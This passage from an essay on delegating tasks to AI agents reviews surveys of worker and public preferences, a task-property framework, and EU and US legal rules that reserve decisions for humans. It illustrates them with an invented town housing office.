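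Respondents most often preferred that a person lead with AI help, and no task had an average score close enough to 4 to count as a preference for full automation. Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 for respondents' own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. Respondents were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skill or creativity. Motivation and risk had no significant correlation with respondents' choices once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

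This weakens the survey as evidence of reasons that don't depend on ability. Much of the reluctance in 2019 seems to have come from doubts about what machines could do, so it may fade as they improve. But those correlations account for only about 27% to 35% of the variation, and some answers suggest other motives. Respondents rated AI's ability at 2.4 out of 5 both for diagnosing cancer and for explaining the diagnosis to the patient, yet the average choice was 2.0 for diagnosing and 1.4 for explaining. They also trusted AI almost as much to read a bedtime story as to schedule a business meeting, but were much less willing to hand over the story, which they found far more motivating.

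These comparisons rest on about five people per task, so the gap between diagnosing cancer and explaining it is three points in total. Respondents also barely agreed, scoring 0.06 for their own tasks and 0.17 for other people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An average for "reading bedtime stories" therefore combines parents who would never give the task up with parents who would sometimes be glad to, and there is no good reason for a typology to treat both groups the same way.

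### Verifiability, reversibility, context and subjectivity

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework based on the work itself instead of people's attitudes to it. The framework describes a task by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality (how much harm failure would do), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. The last four are especially useful because they affect both whether someone should delegate a task and on what terms. The table applies them to an invented town housing office that is considering an AI agent.

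| Property | How it changes the decision | Easier to delegate | Harder to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability: how cheaply someone can check the result | A cheap check makes trust less necessary; a costly one calls for a trusted agent or expensive oversight | Adding up a family's income | Finding out why fewer families apply |
| Reversibility: whether someone can undo the effects | An agent can retry reversible work; irreversible work needs tighter limits and clear liability | Drafting a letter | Sending an eviction notice |
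| Contextuality: how much background and private information the task needs | More context exposes more private data, which limits who should do the task | Translating a public leaflet | Judging whether a family is safe at home |
| Subjectivity: whether success is a matter of preference | A person has to say what counts as good, and usually give feedback several times | Checking that a form is complete | Designing a leaflet that frightened tenants will find reassuring |

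If nobody can easily check a result, Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing the task until someone can check each part. The housing office could have the agent count applications by month and by district, which is easy to check, before anyone tries to explain the fall. The explanation could still be wrong even if every count is correct.

Reversibility also determines what should happen after a failure. If the effects can be undone, the system can automatically pass the work to another agent. If they can't and the stakes are high, it should stop or call a person. In high-stakes work, the agent should also get access only for the task at hand. A letter is reversible until someone sends it, so the office could let the agent draft freely and have a person check the letter just before it goes out. Reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects, however. A family refused help may have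 spent a month sleeping in a car by the time it wins an appeal.

The framework also gives a reason to assign people work that a machine would do better. Junior staff often learn by doing narrow, repetitive tasks, which agents are likely to take over first. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking what trainees can do and giving them tasks slightly beyond their current skill. The housing office might have a trainee assess simple applications while the agent checks her work, so that her mistakes don't harm applicants.

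These properties are proposals, and the framework includes no experiment showing that delegating on these terms works better. It also gives no method for combining the properties when they conflict, as with an eviction notice, which is easy to check but very hard to undo.

### What workers want and what experts think necessary

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts about what agents could do. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Its Human Agency Scale has five levels:

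- H1: the agent handles the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to do it best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

For 46.1% of the tasks, workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale, even after being asked to consider job security and enjoyment. Their most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, however, only 17.1% of tasks passed the midpoint, and several people said they wanted help with tedious work but not with creating content.

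On the agency scale, workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. According to the Stanford SALT Lab's website for the project, workers were two levels above the experts on 16.4% of tasks. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

Shao and colleagues call these the levels that workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered H4 may have wanted to stay involved, or may have expected the AI to do the task badly without her. Better AI would address only the second reason, so the gap between workers and experts may be partly a disagreement about what AI could do in early 2025.

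The experts' ratings are also out of date. They rated mathematician as one of only two occupations where most tasks required continuous human involvement, and less than two years later AI was proving long-standing conjectures.

The researchers also sorted tasks by combining workers' wishes with experts' ratings of capability. Tasks that agents can do get a "green light" if workers want to hand them over and a "red light" if workers want to keep them. Tasks that workers want to hand over but agents can't yet do are opportunities for research, and the rest are low priority. Wishes and capability were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.17), so a typology based on ability alone would assign machines many tasks that workers want to keep. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over.

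In the interviews, doubts about the machine again seemed more common than objections in principle. When asked how they imagined using AI at work, 28% of workers expressed some fear or concern. Of those, 45% mainly distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% (less than 5% of all the workers) were concerned about losing human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control.

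### Delegation in everyday life

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) extended the question beyond paid work. It used 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults each responded to one scenario from each area, giving 2,601 answers. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, from none (0) to all (4).

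Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work averaged a little below 2, and mental health was lowest at 1.51. Overall, 15% of answers favoured handing over the entire task and 16% favoured handing over none of it. Respondents again disagreed more than the averages show. In personal finance, 18.7% wanted no automation and 17.0% wanted the AI to do everything.

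As in 2019, trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. On the five-point scale, each extra point of trust went with wanting 0.47 points more automation, after the researchers accounted for other differences between people and tasks. People also wanted more automation if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. They wanted less if they worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling, but this effect was much smaller, at 0.08 points for each point of worry. The survey therefore supports the idea that people value doing some things themselves, but suggests that this affects their choices much less than trust does.

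People worried a good deal about privacy in mental health and finance, but privacy had no separate effect after accounting for trust. Privacy may still matter, because if someone distrusts an agent that might share her data, accounting for trust would hide the effect of her worry.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale of automation is too crude, and that researchers should separately measure how much of the task the AI carries out, how involved the person remains, who directs the work and who has the final say. For example, one participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. The researchers say participants often wanted this kind of arrangement, but participants explicitly kept approval, review or the final decision for a person in only 8.8% of the usable written answers. The real figure could be higher, because the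 researchers asked only how the AI should do the task, and some participants may have taken their own approval for granted.

The participants also had unusual experience with AI, since more than half used language models at least daily. They were judging imagined agents, and someone who had just missed a flight because of a real agent's mistake might answer differently.

### Whether a preference is a reason

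An employer could use these preferences only to predict resistance. Staff who dislike a system may avoid it or leave, so she would try to persuade them or introduce it gradually. On another view, the preferences are themselves a reason for or against an assignment, even if nobody would resist it. Lubars and Tan wanted to inform the public and researchers without dictating a direction for technology, while Shao and colleagues argue that AI development should follow what workers want.

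A person's wish to keep doing a task counts for more when the task is partly for their own benefit. A father's wish to read to his child is close to decisive because the reading is partly for him, and a recording wouldn't give him the same evening. A radiologist may enjoy reading scans just as much, but she reads them for patients, who would reasonably object to getting worse diagnoses for the sake of her enjoyment. Her wish still counts when the results are about equal and when her employer designs the rest of her job. Patients' wishes have more weight because the care is theirs, but the worker survey did not include the people the work serves.

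A preference for a human may also depend on beliefs about ability. If a client wants a human accountant only because she thinks software makes more mistakes, evidence that it makes fewer should change her mind, and her preference would then give the firm little reason to keep the accountant. If she would still want to discuss her debts with a person, the firm has a reason to keep the accountant that doesn't depend on accuracy. Researchers could distinguish these two kinds of preference by telling participants that the machine is more accurate and asking again. Wheeler and colleagues came close by asking people to suppose that an AI could do the whole task, but they didn't say how well it would do it.

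Fear of losing a job is a serious concern and a good reason for an employer to negotiate or pay for retraining. But it applies to almost any paid task, so it gives little help in deciding which tasks to keep human.

Surveys of preference also cannot replace an assessment of risk. In the 2019 survey, people's willingness to delegate a task was only weakly related to the harm a failure would do. An office that automated whatever people were happy to hand over might therefore automate some tasks where failure would do serious harm and keep people on tasks where it would do little.

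### What the law reserves for people

A legal rule can settle part of an assignment before anyone compares a person with a machine. The four rules in the table give people quite different jobs.

| Rule | What a person has to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Take part in significant decisions about individuals or, under some exceptions, review one on request | In force in the EU, with changes under negotiation |
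| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Oversee a high-risk AI system, with the power to override or stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| US rules on inherently governmental functions | Exercise the government's discretion and make its value judgements, as a federal employee | Defined by a 1998 law that concerns contractors and doesn't mention AI |
| US Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force, as a commander or operator | A department directive, revised in 2023 |

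Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A bank relying on consent or a contract may therefore refuse a loan automatically, but it needs someone who can reconsider the refusal.

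The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay someone to sign whatever the software recommends. Under guidance that EU regulators endorsed in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

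The wording of Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). One amendment would clarify that a company can rely on an exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations follow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original text applies until those finish. Britain has already replaced Article 22 in its version with Articles 22A to 22D, and the new test is whether a person had meaningful involvement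 in the decision (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires companies that make high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, remember that people tend to rely on such systems too much, and override or stop it. They don't have to approve every result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been delayed. They will apply to uses such as hiring before they apply to AI built into regulated products such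 as medical devices.

The American rules on inherently governmental functions were written to limit what the government may pay contractors to do. Congress defined these functions in 1998 as ones so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. They include commanding troops and deciding policy, but generally not gathering information or giving advice. An employee who decides with the help of software is still an employee, so the rules don't directly stop an agency from relying on AI. However, in guidance issued in 2011, the White House's procurement office warned that a contractor's work can come so close to the final product that it pre-empts the official's decision. The same could happen when an AI agent writes a complete ruling for an official to sign, though this extends the guidance by analogy and is not settled law.

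A Defense Department directive requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then letting the weapon select individual targets. Senior officials must review most such weapons before full development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

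### Whether some decisions should stay human anyway

The case for reserving decisions for humans is strongest when the state imposes those decisions on people. Suppose the housing office also decides which families get help with their rent. For every 1,000 applications, officials wrongly refuse 40 eligible families, and an AI agent would wrongly refuse 15 (both figures are invented). Keeping the decision with officials therefore denies help to 25 more eligible families, and anyone who defends it has to explain what those families get in return.

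One reason to keep a task human is accountability. An official can explain why she refused a family, admit a mistake and lose her job over it. Critics can reply that an organisation can answer for a machine, as a car maker does for faulty brakes. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that, in long chains of AI agents, one party should either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. This would get the family compensation and perhaps a record of who delegated what, but there might still be no one who could explain the refusal in terms of what they believed and cared about.

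Legitimacy is a different concern, because an official's authority comes from a law and an appointment. Even a program that predicted election results perfectly couldn't replace the election. However, a legislature can also authorise a machine to decide, as Article 22 allows, so legitimacy seems to require public permission and not necessarily a human decision each time. Defenders of human decisions can answer that no law covers every case. If the rules don't specify whether a grandmother's savings count as family income, the agent's answer will depend partly on choices by developers whom nobody appointed.

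The third answer is dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes the article as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". A family about to lose its home may want to be heard by somebody who understands what that would mean. But an exhausted official can also treat people as objects, and many families would probably choose the more accurate decision if they could not have both. The office could offer both by having an official listen to the family and make sure the agent has all the relevant facts.

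Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that the machine decides better. If the rules promise help to families in "serious hardship", no test can show where serious hardship begins, because that is a choice about values. The figures of 40 and 15 make sense only once someone has made this choice. People could therefore choose the standard themselves and let the agent apply it. That works well for clear cases and poorly for unforeseen ones, so the office would also need officials who can hear appeals and change the standard.

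Officials must also actually make the decisions reserved for them. If they approve the agent's recommendations after a glance, families get roughly the machine's decisions, and the office pays for a human check that earlier evidence on supervision suggests will miss many errors. Tomašev and colleagues warn of what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control takes the blame for the system. They recommend making the overseer slow down and give reasons when a case is uncertain or important, but not so often that she stops paying attention.

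The number of hours an office budgets is a fairly good sign of whether it intends a person to make the decision. If a proper decision takes 40 minutes, 1,000 applications need about 667 hours of an official's time. An office that pays for 50 hours has allowed three minutes for each, which is only enough time to sign off on the agent's decision. It could instead let the agent grant help but leave every refusal to an official. If the agent would grant 700 applications, the remaining 300 would take 200 hours, and a person would consider every case before a family was refused help. This wouldn't suit a fixed stock of flats, where giving a home to one family means refusing another. The officials would also see only the cases the agent would refuse, so the office should withhold the agent's recommendation until they have reached their own view.
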